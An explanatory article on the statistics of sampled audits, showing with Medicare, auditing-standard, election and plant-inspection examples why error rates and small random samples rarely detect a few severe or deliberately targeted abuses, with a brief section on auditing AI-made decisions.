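# How well sampled audits detect rare catastrophic errors and deliberately targeted abuses

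## What a sampled audit measures

In a sampled audit, auditors read some of a large number of decisions, usually a random selection, and draw a conclusion about all of them. Governments, insurers and companies rely on such audits where reading every decision would cost too much. The result is usually an error rate, which is the share of decisions that auditors found wrong, with every error counted equally. An error rate is good evidence about frequent mistakes. It is much weaker evidence about a few grave ones, and weaker still about deliberate wrongs against chosen people that somebody took care to hide.

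*International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the text of an international standard issued by the Irish audit regulator, IAASA, defines sampling in financial audits as applying audit procedures to less than 100 percent of the items in a population, in a way that gives every item a chance of selection. The FRC, the British audit regulator, found in a review of audit firms that sampling is still common despite the arrival of data-analysis tools.

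### From a pile of decisions to a rate

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), for example, runs Medicare, the largest US federal health programme. It measures wrong payments in the traditional, fee-for-service part of Medicare through an audit called Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT).

Every such audit starts from a population, meaning all the decisions the auditors want to draw a conclusion about. Statisticians write its size as N. For the rate that CMS reported for 2025, the population was the claims that hospitals, doctors and suppliers submitted between July 2023 and June 2024. Auditors draw their sample from a sampling frame, the list of recorded decisions they have, which may be incomplete. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors of US listed companies, warns in *AS 2315* that sampling the recorded items cannot reveal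 the omitted ones. An auditor who suspects that a company left sales out of its books has to sample shipping documents instead. IAASA therefore requires evidence that the population is complete. Similarly, no sample from an enforcement agency's log, however large, will find a search or detention that no one logged.

The sample size, n, is the number of decisions that auditors review, and the sampling fraction, f, is n divided by N. A decision's inclusion probability is its chance of entering the sample, which in the simplest design is the same for every decision. CMS instead sorts claims into groups and draws at random within each group, sampling about 37,500 claims for each reporting period.

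A reviewer then gives a verdict on each case. In CERT, an independent contractor checks the claim and the patient's medical records against Medicare's rules on coverage, coding and billing. If the provider sends no records, the contractor counts the claim as improper by default. The reviewer therefore judges only whether the paperwork supports the payment, not whether everyone involved acted honestly.

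Finally, analysts use the verdicts to estimate the error rate for the whole population. HHS's *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025), from CMS's parent department, puts the improper payment rate at 6.55 percent, based on 37,651 claims. CERT reports a share of dollars, while most audits of decisions report a share of cases, but the logic is the same. HHS excluded another 11,410 sampled claims, including some that Medicare's contractors had returned to the provider or had not resolved in time. The rate therefore covers a somewhat narrower set of claims than the one CMS sampled from.

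A rate estimated from a sample needs a margin of error. CMS's *Improper Payment Rates and Additional Data* gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.9 to 7.2 percent for the 2025 improper payment rate. If CMS drew many samples the same way and calculated an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the rate that the same reviewers would have found by reading every claim.

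### What the margin of error leaves out

The phrase "by the same reviewers" matters because auditing standards distinguish two ways an audit can go wrong, and the margin of error covers only one.

IAASA defines sampling risk as the risk that the auditor's conclusion from a sample differs from the conclusion the same procedure would have yielded on the entire population. IAASA describes the auditor's primary concern as a sample that makes a faulty system look sound, because auditors then tend to stop. When a sample makes a sound system look faulty, they do extra work and usually discover their mistake. A larger sample lowers sampling risk, and the confidence interval measures it.

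Nonsampling risk is all the risk that does not come from sampling, above all the chance that a reviewer examines a bad case and does not see what is wrong with it. The PCAOB points out that a failure of this kind would make a procedure ineffective "even if he were to examine all items". The confidence interval does not reflect this risk. If reviewers overlooked half of all errors, the audit would produce a lower error rate with a margin that looked just as credible.

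The PCAOB adds, in the version of the paragraph in force until 15 December 2026, that planning and supervision can reduce nonsampling risk to a negligible level. That may be fair for invoices, where a second document often shows whether the invoice is correct. It is a strong assumption where the person who made the wrongful decision also wrote the file. In such cases the reviewer sensitivity s, the chance that a reviewer recognises an abusive decision on reading it, may be well below one.

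### "How often?" and "is there at least one?"

CMS writes that its improper payment rate is not a "fraud rate". According to a footnote in the HHS data, the payments counted as correct could still include fraud that reviewers did not discern. A supplier who bills for equipment that no patient needed, for example, may pass the review by keeping flawless forged records. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, notes that not all improper payments represent fraud or abuse. An honest clinic fails the review if it has lost a signed order.

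These caveats reflect the difference between estimating how often errors occur, which is CERT's purpose, and checking whether there is at least one serious abuse. An estimate should be close to the true rate, while a check for abuse needs a high detection probability, which is the chance that the audit finds at least one of the k abuses in the population. Finding one is often enough in practice, because a single confirmed case changes what auditors do next. PCAOB holds that discovering fraud ordinarily calls for a broader consideration of its implications than discovering an error does, and IAASA suggests that when deviations share a feature, such as a location or a period, the auditor may select every item in the population that has it.

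Auditors use a separate design, called discovery sampling, for the "at least one" question. PNNL's *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, part of the documentation for a US national laboratory's sampling software, explains it with a contaminated building. The planner divides the surfaces into equal cells and asks how many randomly chosen cells to test for a 95 percent chance of hitting contamination if at least 1 percent of the area has it. The same mathematics works for any finite set of items, including decisions. The planner has to state in advance how small a problem is worth finding, which can be as small as a single bad item, and a short formula in N, n and k then gives the required sample size. The design also assumes that the test never misses contamination in a cell it covers, so it accounts for sampling risk but treats nonsampling risk as zero.

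A sample that serves well for estimating a rate can be a poor one for discovery, for several reasons.

The most obvious limitation is the precision of the estimated error rate. Medicare's fee-for-service spending in the 2025 figures was about $440 billion, so a $100 million fraud scheme would amount to roughly 0.02 percentage points. The rate's confidence interval is 1.3 points wide, which is too wide to show whether such a scheme had started or stopped.

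The sample size an audit needs also depends on whether it is estimating a rate or looking for a few cases. PCAOB lists the number of items in the population as having "virtually no effect" on sample size, unless the population is very small. That is true for estimating a rate, which is why a national opinion poll needs only about a thousand people. But when the number of cases is fixed, a larger population requires a larger sample. If ten decisions are abusive, a sample that is likely to include at least one of them among ten thousand decisions has little chance of doing so among a million.

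The standards also rest on the assumption that some error is acceptable. PCAOB's illustration uses a tolerable rate of 5 percent. If 60 sampled items show no deviation from a required procedure, the auditor may accept the risk that the true rate is above 5 percent. That is a reasonable allowance for missing initials on a payment form, but few people would set a tolerable rate for the deliberate persecution of citizens, and any rate they did set would be far lower.

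According to a National Academies volume on the statistics of auditing, the usual intervals for the total amount of error become unreliable when most sampled items are correct, and the estimated spread falls to zero when the sample contains no errors. Taken literally, a spread of zero would mean complete certainty about the total, just when the auditor has learned least about rare errors. A clean sample, one in which reviewers found no abuse, therefore needs a different reading. PNNL states that the auditor may conclude, with the chosen confidence, that at least a certain share of the population is acceptable, which still allows for some bad cases.

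How much reassurance a clean sample provides depends on the audit's statistical power, which is the chance that it reports a problem of a stated size when the problem exists. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) gives an example from software testing in which audit plans fixed in advance had low power to uncover an AI system's failure modes, and the system often passed. The verdicts were mathematically correct because the system had passed those particular audits, but the paper cautions that readers could mistake them for evidence of robustness.

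Error rates are still useful for tracking change over time. Medicare's has fallen from 12.09 percent in 2015 to 6.55 percent, a trend that only a consistent random sample could document. But CMS needs a separate process to manage fraud risks, and GAO's *Medicare*, a November 2026 report from Congress's audit office, found that this process does not fully reflect the range of fraud risks facing the programme. For instance, medical equipment suppliers might be able to get around the screening meant to keep out dishonest firms, a weakness the annual error rate would not have revealed.

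### Three kinds of wrong decision

Whether an error rate is informative depends on what sort of wrong one has in mind.

| | How frequent | How severe | Is anyone hiding it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary error** | Common enough to form a stable rate | Usually modest, often reversible | No |
| **Rare catastrophic error** | A few cases, in some years none | Grave | No, though it may go unnoticed |
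| **Targeted abuse** | As many cases as the abuser needs, perhaps one | Grave for the chosen person or group | Often yes |

Most of what audits find is ordinary error. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes most improper payments across its programmes to too little documentation for a reviewer to tell whether the payment was proper. In Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, such cases made up 77 percent of improper payments, and CMS says they generally do not indicate fraud. Among the CERT claims from skilled nursing facilities, reviewers found 160 with a missing order.

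A rare catastrophic error is also unintended, but it does far more harm. For example, a database mix-up might send armed officers to the wrong house. Nobody planned the error, so nobody has doctored the record. A reviewer who opens the file has a fair chance of seeing the mistake, but the sample may not include that file.

Targeted abuse is a wrongful decision that someone makes on purpose against a chosen person or group, such as a tax inspector's action against a personal enemy, or the refusal of a permit because a minister's office considers the applicant a critic. Intent distinguishes it from a faulty rule that falls hardest on one minority, which also does serious harm but leaves a pattern across many files that no one is trying to hide. A deliberate abuser can choose the victim, the moment and the wording of the justification, and with some knowledge of the audit can choose them to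 avoid detection. IAASA reminds auditors that deviations "may be intentional". Yet if auditors can show that a case is an anomaly, demonstrably unrepresentative of the rest, the standard lets them leave it out when they project errors onto the population, provided that they still consider its effect separately. This is sensible for estimating a rate, but an institution that published only the rate would omit the most important case.

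### Institutions that decide more than people can read

The gap between the two questions matters little in an office of five people who see each other's work. It widens as decisions become more numerous and harder to follow, since a reviewer who needs a week to understand one file cannot review many.

An enforcement authority that leaves most of its decisions to AI systems could screen more tax returns, freeze more accounts and issue more penalties than human staff could review. It would also have fewer clerks and officers who might notice an improper instruction and refuse or report it, so catching abuse would depend more on the audit.

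Research on auditing AI decisions has so far focused much of its attention on how often errors occur. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies a system that proposes a series of decisions, each with a confidence score, while an auditor reviews some of them. The aim is to keep the fraction of errors that escape review below a chosen target with as little auditing as possible, even if errors change in response to the auditor's earlier actions. This guarantee is useful, but it counts all errors equally, so the rate could stay below almost any target even if a few abuses escaped in a very long run of decisions.

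*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for checking whether people still understand the research that AI systems carry out, comes closer to the "at least one" question. If 25 percent of all contributions would fail the check, 17 random audits per quarter give a 99 percent chance of catching at least one failure. At lower failure rates, the proposal supplements random selection with risk cues, which are signs that a particular contribution is worth checking.

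To compare audit designs on equal terms, suppose that an enforcement authority makes 1,000,000 decisions a year and its auditors read 2,000 of them, drawn at random. Ordinary errors affect 1 percent of the decisions. Ten decisions are deliberate abuses of chosen individuals, such as investigating a journalist on a pretext or freezing a witness's bank account. In the notation above, N is 1,000,000, n is 2,000 and k is 10. The initial assumptions favour the auditors. Every decision is in the sampling frame and has the same chance of selection, and a reviewer who opens one of the ten files recognises the abuse.

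## Why averages hide a few severe cases

Ordinary errors make 10,000 of the enforcement authority's 1,000,000 decisions wrong, an error rate of 1 percent. The ten abuses raise the count to 10,010 and the rate to 1.001 percent. A random sample of 2,000 decisions would contain, on average, 20 wrong ones without the abuses and 20.02 with them.

Chance moves the sampled error rate far more than the abuses do. The standard error, which measures how far a sampled rate typically lands from the true one, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for an error rate p and sample size n. With p at 1 percent and n at 2,000, it is about 0.22 percentage points. The abuses shift the rate by 0.001 percentage points, roughly 1/220 of that. With or without them, the auditors will nearly always find between 10 and 30 errors.

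### The sample that would show the shift

A formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the sample size for detecting a rise in an error rate from p₀ to p₁:

n ≥ [ (z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

Setting z₁ to 1.645 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives 80 percent power. In NIST's example, a factory manager who wants to detect a jump from 10 to 20 percent defective with 90 percent power needs only about 102 items. But the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so detecting a shift one tenth the size takes roughly a hundred times the sample. Detecting a rise from 1 to 1.001 percent would take about 612 million decisions, or about 777 million if the auditors also want to detect a fall, and the authority makes only one million.

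The formula assumes that decisions come from an endless process, but a year's decisions are a finite set. *Sample Design for Audit Populations* (2018), which deals with medical claims, compares such a set to a finite number of coin tosses that have already happened. The number of errors is fixed before the auditors arrive, although nobody knows which decisions are wrong. Adjusting for this reduces the required sample to about 998,000 decisions, all but about 1,600 of the year's total.

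Even if auditors read every decision, comparing error rates would not reveal the abuses. The auditors would know that the rate was exactly 1.001 percent, but they would also have to know that it would have been exactly 1.000 percent without the abuses. If each decision has an independent 1 percent chance of an ordinary error, the yearly number of ordinary errors is typically about 100 above or below 10,000, so ten abuses are too few to stand out. If the authority also prevented eleven clerical mistakes by redesigning a form, its error rate would fall that year despite the abuses.

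A full review could still uncover the ten abuses, because reviewers would read the files and recognise them. The error rate would not reveal so few abuses, however large the audit. If auditors checked 2,000 decisions, they would have an 80 percent chance of noticing a rise in the rate only if there were about 6,000 abuses a year. The same arithmetic applies to any published compliance rate, including those for FBI searches of foreign-intelligence data.

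### Weighting errors by harm

One possible fix is to weight each error by the harm it does. Suppose that an ordinary error does one unit of harm and an abuse does 1,000. The ten abuses then cause 10,000 units, as much as all the ordinary errors together, and the average harm per decision doubles from 0.01 to 0.02. This should be much easier to detect than a change of a thousandth of a percentage point in the unweighted error rate.

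However, the weights help only if the auditors draw the severe cases. About 98 samples in 100 contain none of the ten abuses and give an average near 0.01, half the true value. Nearly all the others contain exactly one, which adds 1,000/2,000, or 0.5, to the average and makes it about 25 times too high. The underestimates and overestimates balance over many repetitions, so the estimate is statistically unbiased. But an authority that audits itself once a year would practically never get a figure close to the true value of 0.02.

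The auditors can't tell from the margin of error that they have missed the abuses, because they calculate it from the same sample. If the sample contains 20 ordinary errors and no abuse, the usual formula gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.006 to 0.014, which excludes the true value. The correct standard error, which takes the ten abuses into account, is about 0.07, some thirty times what the auditors would calculate.

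Accountants met this problem decades ago. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, the National Academies volume, gives results from Frost and Tamura, who studied accounts in which a few items were overstated by varying amounts. The true total should exceed the upper end of a 95 percent interval 2.5 percent of the time. When 1 percent of the items were wrong, it did so 48.5 percent of the time with samples of 100 items, and still 14.4 percent of the time with samples of 800. It almost never fell below the lower end. Frost and Tamura had drawn the errors from an exponential distribution, in which extremely large values hardly occur, so the rarity of the errors was enough on its own to make the upper limit unreliable.

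Tests on real accounting data gave similar results. The same volume describes work by Neter and Loebbecke, who drew 600 samples of 100 items from each of several sets of accounts. In one set, where 1 percent of items were in error, an interval with a stated confidence of 95.4 percent contained the true value about 37 percent of the time. *Sample Design for Medicaid and Healthcare Audits* (2018) favours a different estimator, based on the ratio of disallowed to claimed amounts, but says that in audit populations its intervals may also contain the true value less often than stated.

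### When harm is heavy-tailed

The analysis so far has assumed that every abuse does the same harm, but one frozen bank account might delay a holiday while another bankrupts a firm. Harm is heavy-tailed when a few cases make up much of the total, and the standard model for it is the Pareto distribution. In this model, the share of cases with harm above some level *x* is (*m*/*x*)^*a*, where *m* is the smallest harm and the exponent *a* determines how quickly large cases become rare. If *x* is ten times as high, cases above it are about 16 times as rare when *a* = 1.2 and 1,000 times as rare when *a* = 3.

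A short calculation gives the share of total harm that falls in the worst fraction p of cases. Only a fraction p of cases exceeds the level m·p^(−1/*a*). As long as *a* is greater than 1, the average harm among cases above any level is *a*/(*a* − 1) times that level. The worst fraction p therefore averages p^(−1/*a*) times the overall mean. Multiplying by p, their share of the cases, gives their share of the harm:

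share of total harm = p^(1 − 1/*a*)

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the same formula for wealth, using an exponent that is larger by one.

| Exponent *a* | Share of harm in the worst 20% | In the worst 1% | In the worst 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 76% | 46% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 45% | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 34% | 5% | 1% |

The first row is close to the "80/20 rule" that a fifth of the people own four fifths of the wealth. This rule corresponds to an *a* of about 1.16 (*Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics*, 2013).

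Suppose the harm from wrong decisions follows the first row, and auditors examine 500 wrong decisions at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the worst 1 in 1,000 is about 61 percent (0.999^500). If 1 percent of all decisions are wrong, the auditors would have to read about 50,000 decisions to find those 500. If they read only 2,000, they would find about 20 errors, with a 98 percent chance that none of the worst cases is among them.

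Samples that miss this group miss 32 percent of the harm, so their means average about 68 percent of the true mean. To balance them, a few samples must greatly overstate the harm. A single case from the worst 1 in 100,000 would raise the mean of a sample of 500 to at least five times the true mean. Most samples therefore understate the harm. A single case drawn at random falls below the true mean 88 percent of the time, and as the sample grows, the chance that its mean is too low declines only to 1/*a*, about 83 percent.

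Larger samples help less than usual because a Pareto distribution with *a* of 2 or less has infinite variance. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and here the largest cases dominate the squares so much that this average keeps rising as the sample grows. A real population of decisions has a worst case, so its variance is finite, but a modest sample behaves much as if the variance were infinite. The usual standard error is the spread in the sample divided by the square root of n, so it is unstable because the spread is.

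Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, compared how quickly averages settle under different distributions. For ordinary data, halving the typical error takes four times the sample. For the distributions that sums of heavy-tailed data approach, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(1/*a* − 1), where n is the sample size and a smaller *a* means a heavier tail. With *a* = 1.2, halving the error takes 64 times the sample, so an audit of 2,000 cases would have to grow to 128,000. Averages can settle slowly even when the variance is finite. Taleb calculates that a Pareto distribution with *a* = 3 needs 543 observations to match the stability that 30 give under a normal distribution.

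Rare extreme values also make confidence intervals less reliable. In *A More Robust t-Test*, Müller (2020) drew samples of 50 from a Pareto population with *a* = 2.5, where the variance is still finite. The standard test wrongly rejected the true mean 13.6 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. The rate was 18.8 percent in a population more like an audit's, with 95 percent of the values close together and 5 percent widely scattered. Errors can be much larger when the variance is infinite. In such simulations in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007), 90 percent confidence intervals from two standard methods for the ratio of two averages contained the true ratio less than 20 percent of the time.

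### Evidence that harm is concentrated

War deaths are among the most extreme cases on record. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. The tail they fitted corresponds to an *a* of about 0.65, which implies an infinite mean. The true mean must be finite, because a war's death toll cannot exceed the world population. They therefore transformed the data to remove this ceiling, fitted a Pareto-type tail and converted the result back. For conflicts above 145,000 deaths, scaled to today's world population, the recorded average was about 17.7 million deaths and the estimated true mean about 36.9 million. With other minimum sizes, the estimate was between 1.85 and 2.88 times the recorded average.

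Historians' figures for old wars are rough, but the tail estimate was robust to errors in them. Cirillo and Taleb removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts at random, repeating this 100,000 times, and the fitted tail still implied an infinite mean in more than 99 percent of the trials. The corrected mean is less secure because it depends on the fitted curve holding for wars larger than any in the data, where no war killed more than 19 percent of humanity.

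The study also shows that sixty years without a conflict that killed at least five million people were weak evidence that such wars had become less likely, because these conflicts began 93 years apart on average and the gaps varied by more than a century. Similarly, if an agency's disasters come once in a decade, five years without one is weak evidence that they have become less likely.

The evidence for concentration is more mixed for police misconduct, which is closer to the enforcement authority's work. A common estimate is that 2 percent of officers account for about half of known misconduct. Chalfin and Kaplan (2020), in *How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated...*, point out that sparse data look concentrated even when the underlying misconduct is not. If five complaints fall on five different officers in a force of 1,000, 0.5 percent of officers account for every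 complaint.

Chalfin and Kaplan measured how much chance alone concentrates complaints, using the 2,566 use-of-force complaints that a group of 11,283 Chicago police officers received over five years. The top 2 percent of officers accounted for 26.2 percent of the complaints. When Chalfin and Kaplan assigned the same complaints to officers at random, the top 2 percent still accounted for 18.3 percent, so chance would have produced most of the observed concentration, but not all of it. They also estimated that replacing the 10 percent of officers with the most early-career complaints would have reduced force complaints by only 6 percent over ten years.

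Complaint counts give equal weight to a rude remark and a beating unless researchers separate them, so compensation is a better proxy for harm. *Good Cop, Bad Cop* (Rozema and Schanzenbach, 2019) found that the 1 percent of Chicago officers with the most civilian allegations generated almost five times the number of payouts in civil rights cases and over four times the total damages. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, replacing these 120 officers with average ones would have saved the city over $6 million between 2009 and 2014, or over $50,000 per officer. The total saving would have been around 2 percent of Chicago's misconduct payments, which were nearly $50 million a year over the same period, according to a brief from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research.

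Harm may be more concentrated in groups than in individuals. Jain, Sinclair and Papachristos (2022), in *Identifying misconduct-committing officer crews in the Chicago police department*, used records from 1971 to 2018 to look for groups of officers who repeatedly appeared in complaints together. They found about 160 possible crews, which contained under 4 percent of officers but were involved in about 25 percent of force complaints, city payouts and police shootings. The complaint figure is partly circular because complaints helped define the crews, but this is less of a problem for the payout and shooting figures. A *Correction* (2023) explains that the journal published the article before its editors had resolved reporting issues with the researchers, and that "crew" refers to officers linked through allegations.

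The Chicago studies measure concentration among officers, not among decisions, so they give no tail exponent for the harm of a single decision, and *a* = 1.2 remains an illustration. They do show that a large share for the top few percent is poor evidence of a heavy tail until it has been compared with the share expected by chance.

### Harms with a ceiling

Many harms have an upper limit, which helps auditors estimate the average harm from a sample. The loss from a wrong payment cannot exceed the sum paid, and a wrongly issued parking fine usually costs the driver little more than the fine. As Müller recounts, Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no sample of any size can establish a population's mean without some assumption about the tail, such as a known upper limit.

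The Stringer bound, which the accountant Kenneth Stringer developed for auditing accounts, assumes that no item can be wrong by more than its recorded amount, and it allows for unseen errors as large as that limit. It gives an upper bound on the total error even when the sample contains no errors. According to the National Academies volume, simulations suggest that the bound is at least as reliable as its stated confidence level, and often too cautious.

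Such a bound is more useful when the ceiling on harm is close to the harm in a typical case. Suppose the authority's auditors find 20 errors, each with one unit of harm, and know that no decision can do more than 5 units. The 95 percent Stringer bound on total harm is then about 20,500 units. If the ten abuses each did the maximum harm, the true total would be 10,050, so the bound would be about twice the true total, which is close enough for many purposes. With a ceiling of 1,000 units, the same sample gives a bound of about 1.5 million, roughly 75 times the true total of 20,000. That bound is still valid, but it is too loose to be much help in making a decision.

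Harm with no known upper limit may still rarely reach extremes. Taleb shows that the lognormal distribution, a common model for skewed quantities, closely resembles a normal distribution when its spread is small and a power law when its spread is large. Auditors can therefore infer little about extreme cases from the name of the distribution and have to look at the data.

Cirillo and Taleb use two graphical checks that an auditor could apply to data such as several years of compensation payments or assessed losses from upheld complaints. The first tracks the largest case as a share of the running total. If the mean is finite, this share shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate. The same test on squared values shows whether the variance is finite. For war deaths, the share did not settle towards zero, even for the unsquared values. The second check plots the average excess above a threshold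 as the threshold rises. The line stays flat for an exponential distribution and climbs steadily for a Pareto distribution. In a Pareto distribution with *a* = 1.2, cases above 100 units exceed that level by 500 on average.

An auditor who looks at harm by official or by office can use Chalfin and Kaplan's random reassignment to check whether the harm is more concentrated than chance alone would produce.

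These checks need many severe cases, and auditors tend to have few. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) proposes a plot that works even for distributions with an infinite mean, but in simulations with an effective sample of 20, all its 95 percent intervals covered the true value less often than they should. *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (2014) finds that estimates of the share held by the top few cases are also biased and converge slowly when *a* is close to 1. Müller's more robust test, which models the eight largest and eight smallest observations separately, cut false rejections from 13.6 to 5.2 percent in the Pareto example. In the population that resembled an audit's, it still rejected the true mean 12.2 percent of the time, and it does not apply when the variance is infinite.

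Past records also contain only harms that somebody noticed. If nobody has ever uncovered a politically motivated detention, the plots will look the same whether there were none or ten. An auditor can make a second estimate of the maximum harm by considering the worst that an official's powers would allow them to do to one person with a single decision. This may be close to the typical harm for an office that issues parking fines, but it will be many times higher for one that can freeze accounts or order detention. A low average harm in a sample of that second office's decisions is therefore weak evidence about the total harm.

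## The chance that a sample contains at least one abuse

Averages would not reveal the enforcement authority's ten abuses, but the 2,000 files that auditors read might still include one of them. If auditors recognise every abuse they read, the chance of finding at least one, called the detection probability, depends only on the total number of files (N), the number sampled (n) and the number of abuses (k).

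### Working out the detection probability

The easiest way to find the chance that a sample contains at least one abuse is to calculate the chance that it contains none and subtract that from 1. Suppose an office has ten files, two of them abusive, and auditors draw three at random. The first file is harmless with probability 8/10. If it is, seven of the nine remaining files are harmless, so the second is harmless with probability 7/9. If both are harmless, the third is harmless with probability 6/8. The chance that all three are harmless is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 47 percent, so the chance that the sample contains at least one abuse is about 53 percent.

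With N files, k abuses and a sample of n, the same reasoning gives:

chance of missing every abuse = (N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − k − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

The hypergeometric formula gives the chance that a sample contains no abuse when auditors draw from a finite set and never draw the same file twice. This chance is the number of possible samples without an abuse divided by the number of all possible samples.

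For the enforcement authority the product has 2,000 factors, but it can be replaced by one with only k factors. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, a paper on recounting votes in a sample of precincts, note that the sample and the bad items can switch roles. If the auditors have already picked their n files and the abuses then land on files at random, one after another, the first abuse misses the sample with probability (N − n)/N, the second with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. In the small office this gives 7/10 × 6/9, which is again 47 percent.

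For the authority, the calculation is now short:

998,000/1,000,000 × 997,999/999,999 × … × 997,991/999,991 ≈ 0.9802

The audit misses all ten abuses 98.02 percent of the time and finds at least one 1.98 percent of the time.

The ten factors are almost identical, and each is close to 1 − f, where f is the sampling fraction of 0.2 percent. This leads to a simple approximation:

detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^k

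Here the approximation differs from the exact answer by less than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point, and it never overstates the detection probability. When k × f is small, the result is close to k × f, the average number of abuses in a sample. For example, with ten abuses and a 0.2 percent sampling rate, the chance of detection is about 2 percent.

Plant-health inspectors often use a different approximation. *Sampling of consignments for visual phytosanitary inspection* (2006), a standard from the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO), assumes that every draw has the same chance p of hitting an infested item, so the chance of finding at least one in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)^n. EPPO limits this formula to samples of less than 5 percent of the consignment. In larger samples it noticeably understates the chance of detection, because it ignores that each harmless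 item drawn makes the next one slightly more likely to be infested. If auditors read 259,000 of the authority's decisions, the formula would give a detection probability of 92.5 percent, when the correct figure is 95 percent.

Repeating the audit every year raises the chance of finding an abuse only slowly. If officials committed ten new abuses each year and auditors drew a fresh sample of 2,000 each year, the auditors would have an 18 percent chance of finding at least one abuse within ten years. They would need about 35 years to have a 50 percent chance.

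### How large the sample would have to be

To plan an audit, the auditor chooses a detection probability c and solves for the sample size. Setting (1 − f)^k equal to 1 − c gives f = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/k), and multiplying by N gives n. Aslam and his co-authors add a small correction:

n = (N − (k − 1)/2)(1 − (1 − c)^(1/k))

The correction comes from the denominators in the exact product, which run from N down to N − k + 1 and average N − (k − 1)/2. The auditor rounds the result up to a whole number. Aslam and colleagues prove that the formula never gives too small a sample, and that for c up to 99.75 percent the sample is at most three items larger than necessary. They wanted a formula that election officials could use with a hand-held calculator and legislators could write into law.

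For the authority's 1,000,000 decisions, it gives these sample sizes:

| Abuses (k) | Detection probability if auditors read 2,000 | Decisions to read for 50% | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 500,000 | 950,000 | 990,000 |
| 10 | 2.0% | 67,000 | 259,000 | 369,000 |
| 100 | 18.1% | 6,900 | 29,500 | 45,000 |
| 1,000 | 86.5% | 690 | 2,990 | 4,590 |

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of ten abuses, auditors would have to read about 259,000 decisions, which is more than a quarter of the total and about 130 times the present sample of 2,000. At ten decisions a day, one person can read 2,000 in about 200 working days, but reading 259,000 would take nearly 120 people a year. If there is only one abuse, the chance of finding it equals the fraction of decisions read, so a 95 percent chance requires reading 95 percent of them.

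Election auditors have an advantage because they can work out a minimum k. A fraudster who wants to change the result has to alter enough votes to overturn the winner's margin. Suppose the margin is 1 percent in a county with 400 precincts of equal size. Aslam and colleagues assume that nobody would change more than 20 percent of the votes in one precinct, since a larger change would look suspicious. Moving 20 percent of a precinct's votes from one candidate to the other changes the gap between them by 40 percent of that precinct's votes, so the fraudster must corrupt at least ten precincts. The formula then gives a sample of 103 precincts. A flat 1 percent audit, like the one California requires, would cover four precincts and have less than a 10 percent chance of including a corrupted one.

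Abuse by an enforcement authority has no such minimum. An official who wants to ruin one critic needs to freeze only one bank account, so the auditors have to plan for k = 1, the first row of the table. They can plan for a larger k only if the abuse they fear needs many victims, such as a campaign against all the organisers of a protest movement. With a hundred victims, a sample of 29,500 decisions, or 3 percent of the year's total, would have a 95 percent chance of containing at least one of the abuses.

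### A fixed rate and a fixed number

Whether a large population makes an audit harder depends on whether the number of bad cases grows with it. IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), the international standard for inspecting traded plants, lists the sample sizes needed for a 95 percent chance of detecting an infestation. The middle column of the table below gives the sample size when 1 percent of units are infested, and the last column gives it when ten units are infested. All the figures come from the standard except the last one, which comes from the election-audit formula.

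| Units in the consignment | Sample needed if 1% are infested | Sample needed if ten units are infested |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 155 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 258 | 258 |
| 2,000 | 277 | 517 |
| 10,000 | 294 | 2,588 |
| 1,000,000 | 298 | 258,900 |

For a fixed rate, the required sample size levels off just below 300 as the population grows. Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, compares this to well-mixed sand with a fixed fraction of black grains. A handful is likely to contain a black grain whether it comes from a cup or a beach. But if there are only ten black grains, the handful has to grow in proportion to the amount of sand.

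Ordinary errors tend to follow the first pattern. If poorly trained staff misread one form in a hundred, they will misread more forms when more come in. Targeted abuse is closer to the second, because the number of personal enemies an official has does not grow when the authority starts issuing parking fines. Suppose the authority grew from 100,000 to 1,000,000 decisions a year while the number of abuses stayed at ten and the auditors still read 2,000 decisions. They would estimate the error rate about as precisely as before, but their chance of finding at least one abuse would fall from 18 percent to 2 percent.

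Many institutions audit a flat percentage of cases instead of a fixed number, which is inefficient for finding a problem that occurs at a fixed rate. EPPO reproduces a calculation in which 10 percent of the boxes on a truck contain an infested item and inspectors open 2 percent of all the boxes. If the truck holds 50 boxes, they open one and have a 10 percent chance of finding the problem. With 1,000 boxes, they open 20 and have an 88 percent chance. With 3,000, they open 60 and are almost certain to find it, although opening 29 would give them a 95 percent chance.

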